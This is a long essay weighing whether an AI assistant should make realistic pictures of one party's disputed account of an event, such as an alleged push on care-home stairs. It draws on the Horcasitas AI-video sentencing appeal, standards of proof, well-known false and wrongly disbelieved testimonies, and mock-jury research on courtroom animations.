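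The judges acknowledged that the record didn't show exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it "played a role". This part of the decision is less obvious than the rest, because one might expect the figure's forgiveness to help Horcasitas, yet he received a longer sentence than the prosecution had requested. A warm and forgiving victim may have made the loss seem greater, or Lang might have imposed the same sentence anyway. The appeal court didn't have to choose between these explanations, since it found that Lang's consideration of an unreliable video had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

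Wales told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge and saw nothing wrong with it, because families have only a couple of hours to convey a whole life to a stranger. She stressed that no jury had seen the video and that she had made it only after the guilty verdict. She also thought a soundbite had misrepresented Lang. Lang spoke for about half an hour and, she said, mentioned the video once. Bot Mutiny notes that the remarks quoted in the opinion refer to the video several times.

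She said the family respects the ruling, but told the Associated Press that it felt unfair and asked where the victim's rights were. She is prepared to read the script aloud at the new hearing, before the same judge. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she told Gault. "The delivery method will." Reading it herself would remove the fault the judges identified, because everyone could see whose words they were.

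### What the decision leaves open

*Horcasitas* concerned a video, shown at a sentencing hearing, in which a dead man spoke invented words. His sister, Wales, could only guess what he would have said. The resident is alive and was on the stairs, and her picture would show what she says happened. The judges did not consider an illustrative aid that accompanies a witness's testimony and that the other side can challenge. They allowed the real footage in the video, and they did not hold that AI images are unreliable regardless of purpose.

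The video's emotional power wasn't the court's main ground either. Gault's headline attributes the phrase "undue emotional weight" to the court, but it came from Horcasitas's argument. An emotionally powerful drawing that accurately shows a living witness's account would raise a different issue.

The reasoning does apply to one version of the resident's request. If she asks for a video in which Paula Marsh turns to the camera and admits the push, the assistant would be presenting the resident's beliefs as Marsh's own words. Even a synthetic "hurry up" would attribute to Marsh a tone that the model chose. The resident can report the words herself instead, as Wales can read her script.

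A silent picture of the push is harder to classify. It doesn't speak in the first person, but a realistic one does blur the difference between "she says this happened" and "this happened". An appeal court could extend *Horcasitas* to such a picture because it doesn't reflect a recorded event. It could equally distinguish the picture from that case because animations have always illustrated witnesses' testimony.

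Draft rules on AI evidence won't settle this soon, and they mostly address other problems. Proposed Federal Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine-generated output offered without an expert, such as an AI report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. After a public comment period, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any version more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned a small conference on the draft for the fall of 2026, and the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Under draft Rule 901(c), which deals with deepfakes, a party who calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to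 support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. In 2025 the committee held this draft in reserve instead of publishing it. In Canada, the Federal Court asks parties to declare AI-generated content in documents they prepare for a case, and Ontario's civil rules require lawyers to certify that the authorities they cite are authentic. None of these provisions covers when a party may illustrate a disputed account with an openly labelled AI picture.

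### What a court has and an assistant lacks

Courts can be lenient about one-sided animations because they have other safeguards, including an opponent with a strong interest in finding mistakes. If the resident's lawyer shows an animation in which the carer, Paula Marsh, is one step behind, Marsh's lawyer can object or show another in which she is four steps behind. But Marsh may never learn that the resident has asked an assistant for a picture. The assistant could ask the resident for Marsh's side of the story, but it would get the version the resident remembers or wants to give.

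*Horcasitas* shows how much this safeguard depends on notice. Arizona law, as the family's lawyers read it, did not require victims to disclose their statements in advance. Even the prosecutors said they hadn't known what form the family's contribution would take. The defence lawyer was in the room and could have objected, but didn't, and the appeal took well over a year.

Cross-examination lets the opponent question the person whose account the animation shows. The opponent might ask, "How far behind you was she?", "Did you see her hands?" or "Have you ever told anyone that you slipped?" An assistant can ask the first two questions before it draws anything, and the answers would improve the drawing. It is less well placed to ask the third, because it is working for the resident and has no earlier statements to compare with her answer. The resident also isn't under oath and faces no penalty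 for lying to an assistant.

A judge can hear both sides and then exclude an animation or have a detail removed, but an AI assistant has to decide what is fair while drawing for one side. Judges also make mistakes, and in *Horcasitas* the video impressed the judge himself. But he explained his reasoning in public, so three other judges could correct him. If an assistant draws a misleading picture, nobody reviews it unless someone complains, and by then people may have seen it.

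Jurors also hear a judge's instructions, which they can't skip, at about the time they see the animation. An assistant's closest equivalent is a caption, which anyone can crop off. Rule 107 normally keeps aids out of the jury room so that jurors won't study them without the witness and the lawyers. Nearly all viewers of a picture posted online see it with neither present. They can look at it as often as they like, and the resident isn't there to answer questions.

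The record is the safeguard an assistant could copy most easily, because software can save the request, the drafts and the final picture. But a court's record is useful because the losing side can take it to an appeal court. The carer would have no automatic right to see the assistant's record, and the resident may have good reasons to want it kept private.

Supporters of conditional depiction can again draw a comparison with writing, since people make written accusations every day without a judge or an opponent present. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the missing safeguards alone justify a refusal. But it doesn't support the argument based on court practice, because courts have never approved of showing one side's animation to strangers with nobody there to dispute it.

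The argument is much stronger when the picture will be used somewhere with its own safeguards. If the resident is preparing an exhibit with her lawyer, the judge and the carer's lawyer will examine it later, and the assistant can reasonably leave much of the scrutiny to them. A complaint hearing at the care home offers less protection, but the carer could still see the picture and reply. If the resident wants to post a picture of the push to her followers, the assistant may be the only one to check it before they see it.

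## How far one testimony can be trusted, and whether it matters who gives it

An assistant can compare a picture with the resident's words, but it can't find out whether the words are true. Courts, UN inquiries and newsrooms also sometimes have to act on one person's word. How much supporting evidence they need depends on what they are about to do.

### What one account is enough for

A criminal court may convict Paula Marsh of assault only if the evidence proves her guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A civil court can order her to pay damages for the same push if it more likely happened than not (the balance of probabilities). So she could be acquitted and still have to pay damages. A manager who is 80% sure of the push after hearing the resident is sure enough to meet the civil standard. Courts don't attach a number to the criminal standard, but if they convicted at 80%, one convicted person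 in five would be innocent.

Neither standard requires a set number of witnesses. One piece of evidence is generally enough to convict in English law, with exceptions such as perjury, according to Oxford University Press' *Suspect evidence*. But judges long had to warn juries, merely because a charge was sexual, about convicting on the alleged victim's uncorroborated word. The *Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994* abolished that duty and repealed rules that had barred conviction on one witness's uncorroborated evidence for several offences, such as procuring a woman by threats.

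Courts elsewhere made similar changes. In 2002 the Privy Council in London, hearing an appeal from Grenada, held that the common law doesn't require corroboration in sexual assault cases and left judges to decide whether to warn the jury. The Human Dignity Trust, a legal charity, reports that several Commonwealth courts have reached similar conclusions and that some countries have abolished the corroboration rule by statute.

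These reforms removed the suspicion attached to a whole class of witnesses. They did not change the standard of proof, so a jury that hears only the complainant must still be sure of guilt to convict. An assistant would bring back the old rule if it demanded corroboration from people who describe a sexual assault but not from people who describe a mugging. It would go further than any of the reforms if it treated an account as established because it concerned a sexual assault.

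UN inquiries use a lower standard of proof because they don't decide guilt. According to guidance from OHCHR, the UN human rights office, most have used "reasonable suspicion" or "reasonable grounds to believe", though a few, such as the 2011 inquiry on Libya, used the balance of probabilities. Investigators aim to confirm each piece of information through two other independent sources, but one can be enough, even if it is only the investigator seeing scars that fit the story. Victims of torture or sexual violence may have nobody to confirm what they say. Investigators can then check the details against what they know of the place and the methods used there, and look for a pattern of similar incidents. These checks are better at establishing what happened in a prison than what one named guard did. Aksenova and Bergsmo point out that criminal trials establish individual responsibility, while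 fact-finding missions serve the purposes set by their mandates.

For digital material, many investigators follow the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which OHCHR, the UN human rights office, wrote with the Human Rights Center at Berkeley. Fortuna's *Berkeley Protocol* (2025) lists six phases of investigation: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. An investigator who found the resident's picture online and tried to verify it could trace it back only to her prompt. The picture would be worthless as a record of the stairs, but the prompt, if reliably dated, could show what she was saying at the time.

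Newsrooms often publish before any court has ruled. The BBC tells its staff to corroborate contributors' allegations where possible and to be reluctant to rely on a single source. Staff should also give anyone a programme accuses of wrongdoing a chance to answer, in an interview, a written statement or a phone call. The BBC treats this right of reply as a duty of fairness and notes that it can also improve accuracy.

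| Act | What it normally requires | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Convicting | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Send an innocent person to prison |
| Awarding damages | More likely than not | Make someone pay for a wrong she didn't commit |
| Recording an incident in a UN report | Usually reasonable grounds to believe, with corroboration | Put a false event on the public record |
| Publishing an allegation | A credible source, corroboration where possible, and a chance to reply | Ruin a reputation before any trial |
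| Taking down a statement | A willing witness | Very little, until somebody acts on it |

The thresholds differ because mistakes do different amounts of harm. Let W be the harm of acting on a false account and M the harm of failing to act on a true one. If p is the probability that the account is true, acting does less expected harm than not acting when (1 − p) × W is smaller than p × M, which is the same as:

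p > W / (W + M)

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91%. If wrongly awarding damages is as bad as wrongly refusing them, the civil threshold is 50%. An inquiry that considered missing a real massacre twice as bad as recording a false one could record a massacre at a probability of about 33%.

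A depiction's place in the table depends on what kind it is and how it is used. A floor plan that the resident keeps with her notes is close to a written statement, and an assistant can help her make one without taking a view on whether the push happened. A realistic picture of the carer that the resident posts online is much closer to publishing. M is then smaller than it first appears, because the resident can still tell her story and loses only what the picture would have added. If W is nine times M, the threshold is 90%.

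People who favour depiction can reasonably dispute that ratio. The agency behind Exhibit A-i, the refugee project, thought that nothing would change unless people could see the injustice. If that was true, refusing the pictures would have seriously harmed the refugees. Setting M equal to W lowers the threshold to 50%, but an assistant would still need some idea of how likely the account is to be true.

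### Three accounts that failed

In November 2014 the American magazine Rolling Stone published an article centered on the account of "Jackie", a University of Virginia student who said that seven men had raped her at a fraternity house. The online version got more than 2.7 million views. Just over two weeks later, the magazine effectively withdrew its reporting on her case.

Rolling Stone asked Columbia University's journalism school to find out what had gone wrong with its retracted rape story, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Rolling Stone's investigation* is the result. The reporter, Sabrina Rubin Erdely, had relied on Jackie for the words of three friends who met her that night. Erdely marked their conversation in her draft with a note to her editors that read "she says – all her POV". The published article quoted one of the friends without telling readers that the quotation came from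 Jackie. All three later denied saying what Jackie had attributed to them. Steve Coll, who led the investigation with a colleague, told NPR he was most struck by "how avoidable it was", according to MPR News' *Report on retracted 'Rolling Stone' rape story cites 'systematic failing'* (2015).

The fraternity had no proper chance to reply. Erdely asked its local president to comment on allegations of gang rape, but left out the date and the claim that the ringleader was a member who worked as a lifeguard. After publication, the fraternity checked its records and said it had held no party that night and had no lifeguards among its members. Paula Marsh would face the same difficulty if someone asked her to comment on "an allegation about the stairs". To answer a picture properly, she would need to see it in full before other people did.

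A writer can keep repeating "she said", though the Columbia investigators concede that this can be clunky. A realistic picture has no equivalent, because nothing inside the scene marks the parts that rest on one person's word. The vividness of Jackie's account also helped convince the magazine's fact-checker. An image generator can make any account vivid, including an invented one, so a picture's vividness doesn't show whether the witness is reliable.

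The retraction doesn't prove that nobody attacked Jackie. Police found no substantive basis for the account in the article, but the Columbia investigators concluded that the available evidence couldn't establish whether anyone had attacked her.

A government helped spread the second account. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old Kuwaiti girl called Nayirah spoke at a hearing of the US Congressional Human Rights Caucus. She said she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators at al-Addan hospital and leave them "on the cold floor to die". Her father was Kuwait's ambassador to the United States, but she didn't give her surname.

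The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had organised the Kuwaiti side of the hearing. A lobbying group funded almost entirely by the Kuwaiti government paid the firm, which reportedly earned $5.6 million that autumn. MERIP's *The News Industry* (1992) reports that the firm tested horror stories on focus groups, apparently settled on the incubators as the most effective, coached witnesses and distributed a video of Nayirah's testimony. The firm denied any wrongdoing.

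Investigators could check the story only after Iraq had left. For Middle East Watch's *Kuwait's Stolen Incubators* (1992), researchers visited the hospitals, interviewed dozens of staff and examined cemetery records. They found no basis for the story. It most likely originated in a burial of 30 infants on 24 August 1990, but 19 of them had died before the invasion. Iraqi soldiers had committed many real atrocities in Kuwait, including hundreds of killings, which was one reason people found the story easy to believe.

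Other witnesses had also seemed to corroborate the testimony. A man who called himself a surgeon told the UN Security Council that 120 newborn babies had been buried under his supervision. He was an orthodontist, and he later said he didn't know where the bodies had come from. Other doctors gave figures of 72 and 92. Middle East Watch found that the doctors who reported these burials worked for the Kuwaiti government and had no way of knowing how the babies had died. Suppose a listener starts with even odds and each of three witnesses' accounts has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the accounts are independent, the odds rise to 64 to 1, or 98%. If all three witnesses are repeating one rumour, the odds rise only to 4 to 1, or 80%, and even that assumes the rumour is as strong as one witness's evidence.

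The third account was false in many details but probably true in its main claims. Shin Dong-hyuk became the most famous survivor of North Korea's prison camps through the book *Escape from Camp 14*. In early 2015 he told his biographer, Blaine Harden, that parts of it were wrong. He now said he had spent most of his youth in the neighbouring Camp 18, had escaped to China twice rather than once, and had been 21 rather than 14 when guards tortured him. As Harden explains in his *Foreword to the World Book Night Edition*, Shin still maintained that he had grown up as a political prisoner and had been tortured. His scars were consistent with this, and he knew the layout of both camps.

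One of Shin's corrections shows the harm a picture could have done. Part of his middle finger is missing, and he used to say that guards had cut it off with a knife because he dropped a sewing machine in a uniform factory. He now says that guards smashed the finger while torturing him, and that he invented the factory incident because he was ashamed of how torture had broken him. A realistic picture of his original account would have shown a real injury with a false cause and setting. Anyone who later learned that the scene was false might have dismissed the injury too.

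Shin's changes to his story also hurt other survivors. Kim Hye Sook, who spent 28 years in Camp 18, told Harden that Shin had given North Korea an excuse "to say we are all liars". The Christian Science Monitor's *Celebrated Korean gulag defector changes story* reports that Shin was only one of dozens of witnesses, so the wider case against the camps was much less vulnerable to his changes.

### A true account that police rejected

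In August 2008, an 18-year-old woman in Lynnwood, Washington, told police that a man with a knife had broken into her apartment, tied her up and raped her. ProPublica's *An Unbelievable Story of Rape* identifies her by her middle name, Marie. She had grown up in foster care. According to This American Life, which worked on the story with ProPublica, the first people to doubt her were people who loved her. One former foster mother told police that Marie sounded as if she was reciting a script from a television drama.

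The detectives then noticed that Marie's accounts differed. She had first said that she cut herself free and then phoned a friend, but she wrote in her statement that she had phoned while still tied up. The detectives gave this discrepancy more weight than the marks on her wrists, the shoelace on her bed and the open back door. They pressured her, and she said that she had made the story up. When she tried to take that back, a detective threatened her with jail if she failed a lie detector test. The police charged her with false reporting, and she accepted a deal with probation, counselling for lying and $500 in costs.

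In 2011 detectives in Colorado arrested Marc O'Leary for a series of rapes. They found photographs on his computer of Marie bound and gagged, with her learner's permit on her chest. He had attacked five more women after her. A later review found that the Lynnwood detectives had exaggerated the importance of minor inconsistencies that are common among victims.

Marie's account was true even though it changed, while much of Shin's was false even though it hardly changed for nearly nine years. A psychiatrist who treats survivors of political violence told Harden that he becomes suspicious when someone who has been through profound trauma doesn't tell a disjointed story. So an assistant that judged sincerity by how coherent an account was could easily have trusted Shin and doubted Marie.

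A picture of Marie's account might have made things worse for her. The artist would have had to choose whether to show her phoning before or after she cut the laces, and a detective looking for contradictions could have treated that choice as another version of her story. O'Leary's photographs proved she was telling the truth because his camera had recorded what happened.

Estimates of how often accusations are false exist mainly for rape reports to the police. The Columbia investigators cite a range of 2% to 8%, and The Marshall Project's *How We Reported an Unbelievable Story of Rape* (2015) gives sources for similar figures, including FBI data in which police declare about 5% of reports unfounded. If 95% of the accounts people bring to an assistant were true, most would pass even a 90% threshold.

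This is unreliable for several reasons. The police themselves decide which reports are "unfounded", and Lynnwood's police included Marie's. From 2008 to 2012 they rejected 10 of 47 rape reports, or 21.3%, about five times the average for places of similar size. But many reports never reach a clear outcome, and some of those could be false. Lying to the police is also a crime, whereas people risk nothing by typing a false story into an assistant. And a picture can be wrong even if the accusation is right, as with Shin's finger. If an assistant made realistic pictures of 1,000 accused people and only 5% of the accounts were false, about 50 people would be shown committing acts that never happened.

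Stacy Galbraith, one of the Colorado detectives, had a rule for this uncertainty, "listen and verify". She thought an investigator should listen to the victim and then corroborate or refute the account, rather than start by believing it. An assistant can listen and help someone like Marie put her account in order without pressing her over discrepancies, but it can't verify the account by visiting the apartment and looking at the back door.

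### Whether accuser and accused should get the same help

Within weeks, Marie went from accuser to accused. An assistant that drew only for victims would have had to decide whether she was one, and in 2008 the authorities got that wrong. The roles could also change in the care home. If Paula Marsh, the carer, complains that the resident has spread a lie about her, Marsh becomes an accuser too.

The presumption of innocence is one argument for treating the two women alike, but only a partial one. In a criminal trial, it means that the prosecution must prove guilt and the defendant doesn't have to prove anything. It doesn't bind a software company or stop the resident from saying what she believes. Its rationale is still a reason to be careful with the resident's picture, but not a reason to draw the carer's.

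Supporters of equal treatment can appeal to equality of arms, a principle of European human rights law under which each side in a case must have a reasonable opportunity to present it without being at a substantial disadvantage to the other. Suppose the resident brings a clear animation to a complaint hearing, and the carer brings a letter because the assistant won't draw for people accused of violence. The assistant would then have created the disadvantage. The principle applies to courts, but it is hard to see why a company should want to favor one side in a hearing it knows nothing about.

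An assistant that hears from only one person doesn't know enough to choose a side. If it favoured whoever sounded like the victim, people would soon learn to present themselves that way.

The case for treating speakers unequally is that listeners aren't neutral. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, in which prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a listener to give her less credibility than she deserves. A manager who assumes that old people are confused may do this to the resident. Suppose her account deserves a likelihood ratio of 4 but the manager gives it only 2. Starting from even odds, he ends up 67% sure of the push instead of 80%. Someone might argue that a picture would help make up the difference.

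A picture might correct for the manager's prejudice, but only by accident. If it sways him by a factor of 1.5, his odds that she is telling the truth rise from 2:1 to 3:1, or 75%, which is closer to the right answer. But it would sway him just as much if she were lying. Fricker's remedy is for listeners to notice their prejudice and correct for it, which improves their judgement of the witness. Her idea applies to the accused as well as to accusers. One of her main examples is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whom a white woman falsely accuses of rape and whom a white jury won't believe.

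Unequal power is a better argument. The care home controls the rota and the accident book and chose not to put a camera on the stairs, while the resident depends on its staff to get dressed. Equal access to a drawing tool doesn't make up for that. But an assistant would have to know who had the power, and it can't tell that from who is accusing whom, since a prison guard can accuse a prisoner. Marsh may be a low-paid migrant whom the home would gladly blame to avoid questions about its staffing.

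The most serious worry about equal treatment is that an abuser could have his victim drawn as the aggressor. The psychologist Jennifer Freyd named this kind of response DARVO, for "deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender." A violent husband could ask for a realistic video of his wife coming at him with a kitchen knife, show it to her family and call it his side of the story. If he showed it only to her, it would be a threat. An assistant that illustrated every sincere-sounding account would help him do this.

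Limiting the kind of picture the assistant makes works better than refusing everyone who stands accused. Refusing them all would turn away people who really did act in self-defence, and it wouldn't reliably stop the husband, since he could make the first complaint. If the assistant won't make a realistic picture of an identifiable person in a contested event, neither the husband nor his wife can get a video, but both can get a written timeline and a plan of the kitchen.

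If the limit covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people committing violence, it would favour the carer. It would block the resident's picture of the push and allow the carer's picture of the catch, which shows no violence but implies that the resident's accusation is false. To treat the two women alike, the limit has to cover any realistic picture of the disputed moment in which either of them is recognisable. Developers can check whether an assistant applies the limit evenly by sending it both women's requests.

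The resident still loses more than the carer under that rule, because the carer may be happy if nobody pictures the fall. Someone who cares a lot about unequal power could see this as a reason to reject the rule. But the rule also denies a false accuser the advantage of having their account pictured.

### Soldiers and states

Both problems get harder in wartime. Fighting keeps investigators out, each side has strong reasons to lie, and the person asking for a picture of "what the soldier told me" may work for a government. Iraq refused to let independent investigators into occupied Kuwait. Supporters of depiction argue that witnesses need pictures most where cameras can't go, but that same lack of access let the incubator story last as long as it did. Middle East Watch had come to doubt the story by late 1990, after interviewing doctors and other health workers who had got out of Kuwait,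 so it was possible to question more witnesses even while the hospitals were out of reach.

A state can also put a real witness on camera and control what he says, but even a coerced witness can let slip something his handlers didn't intend. In 2014 North Korea released a video in which Shin's father, whom Shin had believed dead, insisted that neither of them had ever lived in a political prison camp. Harden thinks the father was probably pressured to lie. Yet the video was useful to people who knew the camps, because the father mentioned that Shin had lived as a boy in Pongchang, a town that was inside a camp at the time.

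GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), an investigation by fact-checkers at the news agency AFP, describes a wave of AI-generated videos that began in November 2025, during the battle for the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk. In them, men in Ukrainian uniforms cry, surrender or say that the army forced them to fight. Some of the clips drew millions of views. Many appear to come from OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, and some still had its logo, though other users had covered or removed it. One soldier had the face of Alexei Gubanov, an exiled Russian YouTuber, who complained that many people believed it was him.

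The videos look like testimony, but no soldier gave any. Nayirah's story was false too, but it came from a girl whom journalists could identify, and investigators could compare her claims with hospital records. Nobody can ask a generated soldier for his unit or the name of his commander. Because such clips don't illustrate anyone's account, even the most permissive view of depiction gives no reason to help make them.

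AFP couldn't establish who made the videos. Many of the accounts that shared them were pro-Russian, but some creators may simply have wanted advertising money. Pro-Ukrainian networks shared similar clips of supposed Russian soldiers complaining about their equipment. An assistant that refused to invent Ukrainian deserters but invented Russian ones would be helping one side in the war. Equal treatment is easy to justify here because neither army is a disadvantaged witness who has struggled to be believed.

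Some Ukrainian soldiers have deserted, and one of them might want to describe a real experience, such as how recruiters seized him or how his unit collapsed. If an assistant made a realistic video of him crying in a trench, viewers would have good reason to take it for another fake. The assistant would serve him better by helping him write down the date, place, unit and who else was there, and mark his position on a map. He could then give this record to an investigator or a journalist, who could look for the other men, compare their accounts, and decide with him whether it was safe to publish any of it.

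## Whether seeing one side's version sways judgement

A picture made only from the resident's words gives the manager no further reason to believe her, but the manager may still believe her more. Psychologists have studied this with mock jurors, volunteers who read or watch an invented trial and give a verdict. Only some of them see a depiction of the event. If researchers choose at random who sees it, and the two groups' verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the depiction probably caused the difference.

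### A defendant's story with an animation

*Technology On Trial*, a thesis whose findings later appeared in a psychology journal, describes the experiment closest to the resident's request, in which 238 students acted as jurors in a fictitious murder case. They read the testimony of eight witnesses and heard the defendant give his. Some heard only his voice, some also saw a still visual aid, and others saw a computer animation of his story. The researchers also varied whether other important testimony supported him.

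Students who saw the animation were more likely to acquit, with an odds ratio of 5.08. The odds here are the number of jurors who acquit divided by the number who convict. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 in 100 would acquit without the animation:

Odds with the animation: 30/70 × 5.08 ≈ 2.18

Share who acquit: 2.18 / (1 + 2.18) ≈ 69%

Acquittals would more than double, though they wouldn't rise fivefold.

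A change that large doesn't require any juror to change their mind much. Suppose jurors convict only if they are at least 91% sure of guilt, the threshold that follows from Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio. Suppose also that of 100 jurors, 30 are less sure than that, 39 are between 91% and 94% sure, and 31 are at least 95% sure. An animation that adds no proof should leave the odds of innocence unchanged, but if it leads every juror to multiply them by 1.6, the middle 39 drop below the threshold and votes to acquit rise from 30 to 69.

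Some of the effect could be legitimate. A juror who would lose track of a spoken story might follow it with the animation, and so have good reason to find it more believable. But someone who follows a story better should also notice more easily when other witnesses contradict it. The students who saw the animation were more likely to acquit whether or not the other testimony fitted the defendant's story. The researchers concluded that the animation helped jurors when the story fitted the other evidence and misled them when it didn't.

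That conclusion depends on their finding no significant difference between the two situations. With six groups of about 40 students, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the animation may have helped a contradicted story less than a supported one.

### When the physical evidence disagrees

In 1997 Saul Kassin and Megan Dunn compared neutral animations with partisan ones in a mock trial. Jurors had to decide whether a man who fell to his death from a building had slipped or jumped. Some learned that his body lay 5–10 feet from the building, others that it lay 20–25 feet away.

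The distance matters because a falling body keeps roughly the sideways speed it had at the edge. If the building was 20 metres high (an invented figure), the fall took about two seconds:

Landing 5–10 feet away: about 0.8 to 1.5 metres per second at the edge

Landing 20–25 feet away: about 3.0 to 3.8 metres per second at the edge

A stumble could produce the lower speeds. The higher ones would normally take a run or a powerful leap.

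A neutral animation brought jurors' judgements closer to the physical evidence. In a second experiment, animations showing one side's theory moved judgements away from that evidence. Williams College's *Jury Decision-Making* lists the two clips, a jump and a fall, among the study's materials. The criminologist Gareth Norris writes in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Animating justice?* that a number of jurors wrongly believed that something falling from a height could land 20–25 feet from the edge.

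*A study of the persuasiveness of animation* (Meyer, 1999) found a more reassuring result. Participants read about a woman who had shot her husband, either deliberately or by accident while they wrestled over the gun. The prosecution's animation matched the bullet's path through his body and made people more confident that she had murdered him. The defence's animation contradicted the bullet's path and made no significant difference.

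One explanation is that people reject an animation when they can see that it conflicts with the evidence. They may be able to compare an animated struggle with a bullet's path, but have little idea how far a falling man travels. Meyer's design doesn't settle this, because the animation that failed was also the defence's, and people may have doubted it because of its source. There is no bullet path in the back stairs case, so if the resident's picture is wrong about the push, the manager can compare it only with the carer's word.

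### A four-hour trial in which animation made no difference

Bennett, Leibman and Fetter (1999), in *Seeing is believing; or is it?*, came much closer to a real trial and found no effect. They based their study on an Indiana lawsuit over a 16-year-old girl who suffered severe brain damage when she pulled out onto a main road and collided with a pizza company's truck. Her lawyer had interviewed the real jurors and was convinced that computer simulations had been decisive.

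The researchers showed a four-hour video of the reconstructed trial to 525 students, who then deliberated in 83 juries. For 45 of the juries, the girl's accident expert played seven simulations, lasting about two minutes in all. One showed that the truck would have missed her by about 62 feet if it had been going 40 miles per hour. The other 38 juries heard the expert give essentially the same testimony with an aerial photograph and a chart.

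| | With simulations | Without simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Blame placed on the pizza company | 17.2% | 21.2% |
| Blame placed on the girl | 63.8% | 62.7% |
| Average award to the girl | $1.63 million | $1.69 million |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the first went against the side that showed the simulations. The simulations could still have had an effect, but based on a calculation from the reported statistics, they are unlikely to have raised the company's share of the blame by more than about 4 percentage points.

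Two minutes of simulation might have little influence in a four-hour trial, so the researchers ran a second study with 104 students. They stopped the video straight after the expert's testimony and asked each student for a judgement without deliberation. Those who had seen the simulations put 43.2% of the blame on the company, compared with 39.1% for the others. This difference wasn't significant either, but the sample was smaller, so the true effect could still be up to about 14 points.

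Bennett and colleagues suggest that jurors build a story from the evidence, and that an animation adds little once they have one. Most people can picture a car crash without help. Results from Dunn, Peter Salovey and Neal Feigenson (2006) fit this explanation. Animation influenced verdicts about a plane crash but not about a car crash, according to the summary in *The Impact of Computer Animation Presented in Civil Versus Criminal Trials* (Wheeler and Hartley, 2023).

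Wheeler and Hartley's own experiment, published in an undergraduate research journal, suggests that familiarity is an incomplete explanation. They gave 222 students a short written case about an ordinary road accident in which an SUV driver had run over a cyclist. In the criminal version, 41.2% of those given only expert testimony found the driver guilty, compared with 75.0% of those who also saw an animation (an odds ratio of about 4.3). In the civil version, 55.6% sided with the cyclist without the animation and 60.5% with it, which was not a significant difference.

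Wheeler and Hartley suggest that the animation mattered more in the criminal case because jurors had to be more certain. That could explain a larger effect, but it doesn't explain why, among students who saw the animation, more were willing to convict the driver than to find for the cyclist in the civil case, which requires less certainty. With about 37 students in each group, chance may be part of the explanation.

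People can easily picture someone being pushed down the stairs, which is a reason to expect the resident's animation to add little. But Paula Marsh is accused of a crime, and Wheeler and Hartley found their large effect in the criminal case.

### Still pictures and moving ones

The resident might ask for a single image instead of a video. Still images generally had less effect than animation in these experiments, though the results are uneven.

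| Experiment | Still images | Moving images |
|---|---|---|
| *Technology On Trial* | Fewer acquittals than with animation | More acquittals than with a still or no aid |
| Meyer, prosecution's version | No significant change | More confidence that the shooting was murder |
| Wheeler and Hartley, criminal case | 62.8% guilty, just short of a significant rise | 75.0% guilty, a significant rise |
| Bennett and colleagues | Photograph and chart in the comparison group | No significant difference from the comparison group |

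In Wheeler and Hartley's case, the stills produced nearly two-thirds of the rise that the animation produced, and the difference wasn't significant, so stills can't be assumed to be harmless. Meyer's stills came from the animations, which made the test of movement fair, but they would not have looked like photographs. A photograph-like image of the carer's palm against the resident's back could have a stronger effect than a frame from a 1990s animation.

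Movement may be persuasive because it connects events for the viewer. Norris (2014), in *The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making*, reviews research on how jurors turn scattered evidence into a causal story, and argues that an animation gives them one ready-made. An animation may also make the event easy to bring to mind, and people can mistake that ease for a good reason to believe it. If Norris is right, the five boxes suggested for the resident are persuasive in some of the same way, since they also put events in order, though their gaps at least show the manager where the story is incomplete.

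### What viewers add to a picture

A picture can lead people to conclusions that no witness has offered. In *The effect of different imaging techniques for the visualisation of evidence*, Errickson, Fawcett and colleagues (2019) played 91 mock jurors a recording of an invented trial about a man with a fractured skull. As in the back stairs example, the question was whether he had fallen or someone had pushed him. The jurors saw photographs of a skull, saw a 3D computer image of it, or handled a 3D-printed copy.

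Among jurors who saw the photographs, 25% found the defendant guilty, compared with 24% of those who saw the computer image and 45% of those who saw the printed copy. These differences weren't statistically significant. Every juror saw some kind of visual, so the experiment can't show whether seeing a visual at all affected verdicts.

Of the jurors who voted guilty, 62% gave the force needed to break the skull as a reason, although nobody in the trial had discussed force. Errickson and colleagues conclude that the jurors had interpreted the evidence for themselves. A picture of the resident lying twisted on the landing could likewise lead the manager to infer a hard shove, even if it didn't show the carer.

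Camera position can also change who viewers blame. In an experiment that Norris describes in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies article, people watched the same two-car collision from one of three angles. When the camera faced one of the cars, 92% blamed that car, compared with 43% when the view was from overhead and 34% when it was from inside a car. A generated image also has a camera angle, and the resident may not realise that it could affect what viewers think of the carer.

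A depiction that ends with the injury also creates hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. Neal Roese and colleagues tested this in 2006 with 117 students, using animations of road accidents that a company had prepared for real court cases. One 19-second clip showed a car pulling out to overtake a lorry and hitting an oncoming truck. Some students saw the whole clip, and others saw a version that stopped before the collision. The researchers told those who knew the ending to disregard it and estimate how likely an accident had been.

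Students who knew how an accident had ended couldn't disregard the outcome, whether they had watched an animation or read a text with diagrams. But animation could double this hindsight bias, according to the University of Illinois' *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say*. The psychologist Neal Roese concluded that animation makes people more punitive.

This could hurt Paula Marsh even if everyone accepts her version. Suppose the resident's family stops claiming that Marsh pushed her and argues instead that Marsh should have offered an arm on the stairs. A video that ends with the resident on the landing would make the danger look obvious from the top step. Marsh's own video of her failed catch would have the same effect, so she might be better off with a diagram showing where each woman stood before the fall.

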